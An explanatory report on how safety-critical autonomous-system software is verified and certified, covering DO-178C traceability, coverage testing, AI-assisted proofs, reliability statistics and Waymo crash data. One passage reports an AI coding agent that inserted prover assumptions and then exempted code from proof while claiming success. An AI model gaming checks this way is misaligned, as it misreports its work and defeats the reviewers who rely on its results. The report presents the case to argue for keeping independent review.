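# Black-box and white-box components in safety-critical autonomous systems: what counts as verifiable and who decides

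## What are black-box and white-box components?

Driverless cars, drones and other machines that act without a human operator combine two kinds of software. Engineers write one kind by hand from a list of requirements, as they have done for decades with brake and flight-control software. The other kind, called learned components, gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Both kinds can be safety-critical, meaning that a failure could injure or kill someone, so somebody has to check them before the machine goes into service.

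In a white-box component, an engineer can trace each internal part to a requirement and check it against that requirement. A component is a black box if nobody can match its internal parts to the requirements, even with access to all the code and numbers. In *IDDMBSE*, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) call the mixture of conventional and learned parts the defining feature of today's autonomous systems. They also write that industry still plugs the learned parts into a conventional design as black boxes and works out the safety argument afterwards.

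### A car with three parts

A driverless car might have a pedestrian detector, a planner and an emergency-braking function. The detector is a trained neural network that turns each camera image into a list of people and their positions. The planner is written by hand and picks the car's path and speed. The emergency-braking function is also written by hand and is only a few lines long. It divides the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead by the car's speed and applies full braking when the result falls below 1.5 seconds.

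Verification means checking that a component meets its stated requirements. The braking function is easy to verify by feeding it distances and speeds and checking that it brakes below 1.5 seconds and not above. Validation means checking that the stated requirements are right for the real use, and the braking function can fail this check. A car at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, and the rule starts the braking at a distance of 1.5v. If we ignore the delay before the brakes take effect, the car stops short of a stationary person only when v²/(2a) ≤ 1.5v, which simplifies to v ≤ 3a. On dry asphalt a is about 8 m/s², so the rule works up to 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. On a wet road with half the grip it works only up to 43 km/h, so a car travelling at 60 km/h would hit the person even if its code had passed every verification test.

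The maker can write a better rule or keep the car off that road. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the maker intends a system or component to work. If the maker restricts this car to speeds up to 40 km/h and unfrozen roads, 1.5 seconds is good enough.

Arithmetic is enough to verify the brake because someone had already considered rain. Much of validation is a search for what nobody has considered. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that under ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, verification covers the hazardous scenarios that developers know, while validation looks for those they do not yet know. Users can give only limited help in advance, because some of their needs become apparent only when a prototype fails to meet them.

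An integrity level is a grade that sets how much evidence a component needs, according to the harm its failure could cause. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) gives level D as the highest in the car industry's scheme. A brake would be near the top of such a scale and a seat heater well below it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even a modest system can need a large safety case. SMIRK, which Borg and colleagues built, resembles the example car. It is an open-source program that detects pedestrians with a neural network and brakes for them inside a simulator. Although they deliberately gave it a minimal operational design domain, the method they followed for its learned component still called for 34 separate items of evidence.

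### Three meanings of "black box"

People use "black box" for at least three different conditions, and the remedies differ.

A component can be a black box because its supplier *withholds* its internals. If a supplier sells a car maker a sealed detector, the assessor sees only images going in and positions coming out. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the term in this sense, defining a black-box module as one known only by its inputs and outputs. Withholding limits what the assessor can verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that exact mathematical proofs about a network require complete access to its structure and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A contract or law can solve this problem by requiring the supplier to give access. The problem is also not specific to neural networks, since a conventional brake controller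 can arrive sealed too.

A component's internals may be *unintelligible*. The assessor can inspect every file and weight and still not understand how the component works. This depends on the assessor and the available tools, so better explanation methods could reduce the problem. SMIRK is an example, because anyone can download it but its networks' outputs come without explanations.

The inside may also be *untraceable*, meaning that no internal part corresponds to a requirement. In the emergency brake, the 1.5-second requirement corresponds to one comparison on one line, so a reviewer can spot a requirement with no code or question a line of code with no requirement. But if the detector is required to find a child stepping out from behind a parked van 20 metres away, the reviewer can't look for a corresponding line. Training adjusted all the weights together against all the examples, and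 the requirements document specified none of those weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this argument about aviation software and quotes an earlier report on neural networks in aircraft, which called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

That work also cites non-deterministic output as a cause, which is a weaker point. A trained network on fixed hardware normally returns the same answer for the same image, but it still lacks the link.

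Untraceability matters most for certification, which conventionally relies on a documented link from each requirement to the design, the code and the tests, and back again. Neither disclosing the network's weights nor explaining its behaviour supplies that link. If the supplier hands over the weights, the assessor can run more kinds of analysis but still has nothing to match to the requirement about the child and the van. If researchers produce a readable set of rules describing what the detector does, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, doubt that this would be enough for very large networks. They expect the relation between such rules and the network's actual mechanism to be very different from the relation between a program's source code and its compiled machine code. A compiler produces machine code by translating the source, but the rules are a summary extracted from the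 network afterwards and can omit a fatal case.

Baras and colleagues model the learned parts of a robot as blocks in a system diagram and attach requirements to them, so an engineer can trace "find pedestrians" to the detector as a whole. They attribute the industry's trouble with learned parts to method rather than technology. That view has merit at the level of the whole system, but the engineer still can't trace the requirement to anything inside the detector.

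Black-box and white-box *testing* are ways of choosing tests, not kinds of component. In black-box testing, the tester works from the requirements and compares outputs with what they should be. In white-box testing, the tester uses the internal structure, for instance to make sure that every branch of the code runs at least once. Either method works on either kind of component. A tester can test the emergency brake without reading its source code, or choose test images that activate as many of the detector's neurons as possible, which is white-box testing of a black-box component.

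### Model-based and data-driven design

Harel and colleagues draw a related distinction based on how engineers make the two kinds of component. In model-based design, people write the rules and steps by hand, while in data-driven design an algorithm produces the mechanism from examples. They list six differences: the stages of development, the requirements, how explainable the result is, whether it breaks down into meaningful parts, how to test and verify it, and how to certify it.

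Most of the list follows from the requirements. Harel and colleagues give the example of a rule that brakes must engage when the car senses a stationary obstacle too close for its speed. Engineers can implement this rule in several ways, and a reviewer can check any implementation against it. For a component that learned to avoid collisions from good and bad examples, it is unclear how to state the requirements, either before it is built or when it is tested. Without stated requirements, engineers have little to break down into parts, and testers have no firm standard for a pass.

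They want engineers to combine learned and model-based components rather than avoid learning. For example, learned software could read the traffic signs, and a model-based rule could then keep the car below the speed limit. Lane keeping is harder to divide. A model-based component might suit a clean, well-marked motorway and a learned one a road covered in sand, but another component, itself either model-based or learned, would have to decide whether there is sand on the road. They also warn against expecting too much from handcrafted components, because even a system with no learned parts would face streets that its designers could not foresee.

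Joseph Sifakis, one of the three and a founder of model checking (a technique for proving properties of software automatically), had put the matter more starkly a year earlier in *Autonomous Systems* (2018). He argued that engineers guarantee a critical system by building an abstract model of its behaviour and proving that the model meets the critical goals, so each component needs a behavioural model. He wrote that machine-learning techniques do not lend themselves to such modelling and "should be treated as 'black boxes'". His complaint comes closest to untraceability, because reading the weights does not yield the model needed for the proof.

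Sifakis returned to the question in September 2026 with *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, which describes AI systems as "opaque, empirical, and unpredictable" for much the same reason. Conventional software has an operational semantics, a precise account of how each step changes the state of the machine, which engineers can use to prove properties of the software. Sifakis argues that neural networks have nothing comparable that supports proofs of safety. He grants that researchers have proved restricted properties, such as that small changes to a given input do not change the output, but denies that these results extend to the behaviour of a whole vehicle.

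The point about semantics is too strong if taken literally. A network is a sequence of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, and one can state exactly what each does. For the pedestrian detector, we lack an explanation of how that arithmetic connects to the word "pedestrian". Sifakis's own 2026 paper is compatible with this reading. It distinguishes "technical" systems, for which a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs defines correctness, and includes among them some AI controllers that take physical quantities as input and output numerical commands. For a network of that sort, the connection may be quite direct.

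### Hard cases

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small neural networks from plain-language specifications, with no training data. One network performs five arithmetic and logical operations on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. A computer tested all of them in 4.5 seconds, and every answer was right.

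The run of 327,680 inputs is a proof for standard 32-bit arithmetic, though not for hardware that takes 16-bit shortcuts. Computers round when they add, and the rounding can depend on the order of the additions, so a network that passes on one chip might fail on another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a condition that rules this out. They count each term entering a unit of the network as a whole-number multiple of the smallest fraction used there. If the sizes of these multiples sum to no more than 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, standard 32-bit arithmetic adds the terms without rounding, whatever the order. The arithmetic network stays well under this limit.

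Another of their networks computes the day of the week. The first version was off by one day for every date because the language model had written a 4 where a 5 belonged. Changing that constant made the network correct for every date from 1600 to 2399. This is how a programmer fixes a bug, and it shows that a neural network can have a part with a known function, so a component is not a black box just because it is a neural network.

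Those networks were never trained. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress large tables that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Each network for horizontal manoeuvres covers 53,792 table entries, and each one for vertical manoeuvres covers 4,053,465. The researchers compared every network with its table at every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a small correction table. Together, the network and its correction table match the original table at every entry, although nobody can say what any particular weight is for. A black-box component can therefore pass a complete check against its requirement. However, the check covers only points on a grid, with 41 bearings for the whole circle, and a real aircraft can approach from a bearing in between. The comparison also doesn't show whether the original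 table gives good advice, which is a question of validation.

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, and an algorithm can learn one from data. Suppose the example car uses a learned tree to decide which obstacles warrant an emergency stop. With five questions on each path, the tree has at most 32 endings, and an engineer can read them all in an afternoon. If one path leads to not braking for a stationary obstacle lower than 0.9 metres, the engineer can immediately see that the obstacle could be a seated toddler and remove the path. Although the tree was learned from data, it is close to a white box because a person can justify or reject each path against a requirement afterwards. Averaging the votes of 500 deep trees, a common way to improve accuracy, removes this advantage.

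The opposite extreme is an old program of several million lines whose programmers have retired and whose requirements nobody kept up to date. People wrote every line, presumably for a reason, but an assessor who cannot recover those reasons is no better off than with the neural-network detector. Harel and colleagues note that good practice recommends readable, well-commented code, but people don't always write code that way. Unlike the detector's weights, however, the program's lines were once linked to purposes, and with enough money a team could rebuild many of those links or rewrite the program.

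Whether a component is learned or hand-written does not settle whether it is opaque or whether anyone can check it. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, rightly hedges when it calls rule-based approaches "often" more transparent and easier to verify than learned ones. In practice, learned components do tend to be opaque and hard to check, and the pedestrian detector suggests why. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,000 different forms, and no table lists which of them contain a person. Nobody has managed to write down what a pedestrian looks like, pixel by pixel, which is why engineers train a detector and why they have so little to check it against.

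## How does conventional certification make software checkable?

Aviation has worked out the link from requirement to code in more detail than most industries. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software complies with the regulations. A company that chooses DO-178C, however, has to meet every objective that applies to its software.

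How many DO-178C objectives apply depends on the software's level, which is aviation's version of an integrity level. The level is set outside DO-178C. Engineers first follow ARP4754B, the standard for developing an aircraft and its systems as a whole, and assess what would happen if each function failed. The software team then receives a level and the system requirements its software must fulfil. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* places ARP4754B above both DO-178C and the matching standard for electronic hardware. The finished parts return to the system level for the final checks.

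| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much higher crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
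| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives require checking by someone other than the author. The big jump is from level D to level C, the first level at which developers have to account for the program's internals.

### From requirement to code and back

Cars don't have to meet DO-178C, but the example car's emergency brake is small enough to illustrate the whole process. Suppose a test version of the car has a safety driver with a brake pedal, and the engineers rewrite the braking rule as follows.

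- System requirement: the car shall stop before it hits a stationary obstacle, and the safety driver shall be able to brake at any time.
- High-level requirement: the software shall command full braking when an obstacle is within 20 metres and the car is faster than 10 km/h, or when the driver presses the pedal.
- Low-level requirements: set "obstacle" to true when the distance reading is below 20 metres; set "fast" to true when the speed is above 10 km/h; command braking when both are true or the driver brakes.
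- Code: `brake := (obstacle and fast) or driver_brakes;`

A reviewer can check each step against the one above it. The car needs about 15 metres to stop on a wet road from its limit of 40 km/h, so 20 metres is enough. The 10 km/h condition lets it park close to a wall. A compiler then turns the code into machine code, which testers run on the computer that will go into the vehicle. They write their tests from the requirements, for example one with an obstacle at 19 metres and another with an obstacle at 21, and record which requirement each test checks.

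The trace also has to work backwards, from code to requirements. Say a programmer has added a line that ignores the distance sensor for two seconds after start-up, because its first readings are garbage. A reviewer who starts from that line finds no requirement for it. The developers can delete the line or record what it does as a "derived" requirement, one that arose during design. If they record it, they must send the requirement to the safety assessors, who may point out that a child could be standing in front of the car when it starts.

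In *Explicate ’78*, the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. At level D, the two main steps are to show that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the machine code satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements and source code enter the argument at level C, and Holloway and Graydon treat the low-level requirements as grounds for confidence in the two main steps. On this reading, a black-box component conflicts with the standard mainly from level C upwards. Even at level D, though, somebody has to write a high-level requirement that a test can check, which is already hard for the pedestrian detector.

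They also looked for reasons why meeting the objectives should be enough, and in many places found none in either the standard or its supporting document. The committee behind DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why. Without a stated account of what an objective contributes, nobody can show that a new kind of evidence about a neural network is an adequate substitute for it.

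### Have the tests reached all the code?

Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement mentions, like the line about the first two seconds. Developers therefore record which parts of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the previous edition of the standard.

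The brake's decision, "(obstacle and fast) or driver brakes", has three conditions. For MC/DC, the testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In general a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, so this one needs four:

| Test | Obstacle | Fast | Driver brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
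| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, 1 and 3 only in the speed, and 3 and 4 only in the pedal, and the result changes each time. Three tests can't isolate all three conditions, because at most two pairs among them can differ in a single condition. Testing every combination would require only eight tests here, but a decision with ten conditions would require 1,024, compared with 11 by this method.

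Full coverage can still leave a fatal mistake in place. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "obstacle and (fast or driver brakes)". All four tests still pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but the driver's pedal does nothing when the sensor reports no obstacle. Changing test 4 to "no obstacle, fast, driver brakes" would expose the mistake and keep full coverage of the intended decision. A tester who had read "at any time" in the system requirement would probably have tried that case. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing. It can reveal that the tests missed something, but choosing good tests still depends on the requirements.

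### One photograph covers the whole network

The code that runs a typical neural network is short. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the results and, in a very common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. A few loops repeat this until the last layer. Apart from checking whether a loop has finished, the code's only decision is whether a sum is negative, and that decision has a single condition.

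When a pedestrian detector processes one photograph, some of its thousands of sums will come out negative and others positive. That single run executes every statement and takes every decision both ways, and because each decision has only one condition, it also meets the MC/DC requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise note that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network. Coverage would be just as high if the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, although the car would then be unable to detect pedestrians.

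DO-178C classes numbers that change a program's behaviour from outside the code as parameter data, and developers must show that these data are correct and complete. A neural network's weights seem to fit this category, but a reviewer can't check each weight against a requirement, as they can with the 20-metre figure for the brake.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the body that publishes ARP4754B, set out such problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), its "statement of concerns". In Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary there are six:

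- Existing standards, at both system and software level, make no provision for specifications that consist of data or for the uncertainty of probabilistic designs.
- Models defined by data don't fit the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and describing a design.
- The quality of a model depends on whether its training data are complete, correct and representative.
- Conventional methods are poor at predicting and detecting unintended behaviour in such models.
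- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what a model does.
- Statistical measures of a model's performance bring uncertainty into the conventional systems around it.

The second concern is the broken trace, and the fourth and fifth largely follow from it. The third is a different kind of problem. Training data partly serve the purpose that requirements serve for the brake, so a data set without wheelchair users resembles a missing requirement, except that no reviewer can find the gap by reading a list. The last concern affects parts that are otherwise sound. Even if the example car's planner steers flawlessly around every pedestrian on the detector's list, somebody still has to decide what it should do if the list is right 99% of the time. The committee later drafted a separate standard for machine learning.

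### Proof in place of tests

Even for conventional code, tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If the brake software reads distance and speed as 16-bit numbers, and the pedal as pressed or not, there are about 8.6 billion possible input combinations. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how developers may use proofs as certification evidence in place of some reviews and tests. Tests on the real computer are still necessary because a proof about a program can't reveal a badly soldered sensor connection. The FAA recognises the supplement, but only for use with DO-178C.

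DO-333 covers three families of methods, and NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* applied each of them to the same two-channel flight guidance system. In theorem proving, people or programs write a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. A model checker goes through every state that a model of the system can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. It would have found a flaw in the example car's original brake, which calculated distance divided by speed and therefore divided by zero whenever the car stood still.

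Two well-known projects show how much work theorem proving used to take. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do only what a formal specification allows, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows, among other things. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, roughly half of which went into reusable tools and methods. The researchers had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine-level code were correct.

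Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the machine-level code generated by their compiler, CompCert, behaves as the C source prescribes. This took three person-years and about 42,000 lines of proof and definitions. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in other compilers, but in six years of processor time they found no wrong translation in the proved part of CompCert.

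These costs kept proof rare. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) still named hand-written proofs as the main reason verified software was the exception.

### Proofs written by AI

That reason is weakening quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how the two researchers and a set of AI agents verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and found 11 bugs in the kernel. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is well under one person-year. The theorem differs from seL4's, so the comparison is rough, but the effort was far less than a tenth of what seL4 took.

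In some ways their theorem is also stronger than the original seL4 result. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it holds when several processor cores run at once and when the power is cut at any moment. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem guarantees that the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages, but not that it will print anything. An equivalent theorem for a brake controller would not guarantee that the braking command ever arrives.

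The proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The proof checker verifies it, so people only have to read the theorem and its assumptions, including a formal model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model for their type of processor and found a bug in that too.

Other projects suggest that the xv6 result can be repeated. For *SafeJIT* (2026), agents guided by one researcher wrote a JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs, together with proofs down to the machine code. The first version took about ten working days. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one person spent five weeks directing agents on work that ran from an application through a verified compiler to a processor design ready for manufacture. Hickey argues that proof now saves effort instead of adding to it,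 because it lets one person safely direct far more machine-written work than anyone could review.

Agents without this kind of guidance still fail often. The system in *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) proved 60% of 280 hard statements about C programs and Linux kernel code, up from 47% for the best earlier system. Some of the remaining statements may be unprovable, so its success rate on provable statements could be higher.

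The case closest to industrial practice is *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), in which agents wrote security software in SPARK, a language that makers of high-integrity systems already use. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand, but the estimate rests on one encryption component that took a junior developer six weeks and the supervisor about six hours. For most of the software, the proofs show only that the code won't fail while running, for instance through an overflow, and not that it computes the right result.

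When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. A human reviewer caught the inserted assumptions, which is a reason to keep the independent checks that levels A and B already require.

These results suggest that a component can be verifiable without being simple. It is now practical to prove theorems about a kernel running on eight processor cores, even though such a kernel is complex.

 

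Engineers used to keep proved components tiny largely because proofs took so much work, but proofs are getting easier. The theorem still has to be simple, since a person must be able to read it and agree that it captures what the component should do. The emergency brake's theorem fits on one line. Easier proofs don't help with the pedestrian detector, because nobody can write a theorem that captures what it should do. An aviation applicant would also still have to meet the rest of DO-178C's objectives, so easier proofs alone don't get larger components into aircraft.

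### Correct code for the wrong requirement

Two of the defects in Philipp's collection remained after every proof had passed. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent one. In the other case, an encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

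DO-178C has the same limit by design. Holloway and Graydon point out that safety and correctness are different, and that the standard can treat correct software as safe only because it assumes that a separate process has supplied all the requirements needed for safety. If those requirements are bad, developers who follow the standard will still implement them correctly. For example, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes largely did what its requirements specified.

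The software level depends on the same outside process. If the safety assessors wrongly give a function level D when its failure could destroy the aircraft, the developers have 26 objectives to meet instead of 71, and critical errors are more likely to go undetected. Holloway and Graydon doubted in 2018 that the two processes could stay separate for much longer, because software was taking over more functions and becoming harder to separate from the system around it.

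## Can testing alone show that an opaque component is safe?

Many of DO-178C's objectives rely on a trace from requirements to code, which a trained network lacks, and the standard does not require measuring the software's failure rate. An alternative is to run the component for a long time without examining its internals and count the failures. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how rare the failures have to be.

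### The rule of three

Suppose a component has the same small probability p of failing in every hour of operation, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p has to run the test for so long that a component with a rate of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

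(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. To show that a component fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours.

In civil aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The limit is reasonable because even if a critical system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and an airliner has many critical systems.

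Road deaths are more common, so measuring their rate takes less testing. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses human drivers in 2013 as its benchmark.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
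| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

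A car that is safer than human drivers can also easily fail the failure-free test. With half the human death rate, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

### Looking for a way round

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to avoid these numbers. One is to extrapolate from the improvement as testers fix each bug they find. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

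Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, while a flight-control computer that handles ten or more inputs a second would need over a million years.

Developers could also have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output of the three versions. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Without assuming independence, testers have to check for shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same failure-rate limit.

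Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant and that the tester learns about reliability only by watching for failures. They note that the problem gets harder if the probability varies. Littlewood and Strigini relax the second assumption by using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it with evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ failure-free hours would put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

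An assessor with stronger initial beliefs can claim more, but needs grounds for them. Littlewood and Strigini considered two possible grounds, the maker's record and proof. If the maker's n earlier products all met the target, and the assessor began with no opinion of the maker's methods, the chance that the next product meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. They thought proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that the set of such problems "is now empty", though the verified kernels have since changed that.

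They also assume that failures arrive at a constant rate and that test conditions match real use. Their argument concerns what people can know before a system enters service, and a system could be extremely reliable even if no one could show it. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the message but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. The claims an assessor can make depend on the system and the evidence.

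### Starting from what is already known

Few assessors could say how likely they think each possible failure rate is. With conservative Bayesian inference, they supply only a few statements they can defend, and the method fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the system. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to road deaths.

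Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. That leaves a 10% doubt. In the worst case, a car that misses the target is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving it. The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds are approximately

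θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

where θ is the initial confidence, p the human death rate and ε the target rate. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

In the formula, the number of test miles needed depends heavily on the initial belief. Someone who starts 95% sure needs no miles, while someone who starts at about even odds needs roughly the original 275 million. The assessor therefore has to justify starting at 90%. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that would take eight earlier cars of the same kind that all turned out to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Establishing this by testing alone would take more than 27 billion miles for each car.

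Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of confidence would be a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify that subsystem by conventional methods. Much of the confidence would then come from a white-box component, so the argument for safety would no longer depend on testing alone.

Even a cautious method can mislead if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a component that decides whether to block a car's planned action. The component can fail by blocking a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one, but a log may record only that it failed. In one example, the component fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who distinguishes the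 two types of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one who doesn't would accept about a thousandth as many.

### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's counts come from the crash reports that US operators must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven, and covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo's researchers weight the benchmark towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and raise the human figure for injury crashes because about 32% of these are never reported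 to the police.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian, with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist, with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle, with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

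The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against a benchmark of 404. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 88 against a benchmark of 169.

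Waymo's researchers have published the method and two earlier comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports an 80% lower rate of injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, so the estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. The second comparison, at 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types. Its main results, listed in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

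The benchmark's national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit these cities, but removing that correction entirely would still leave about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

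The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to NetChoice, a technology-industry lobby group, although The Drive considered the limits of the available data the study's main lesson. Because several methods agree, there is little doubt that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets.

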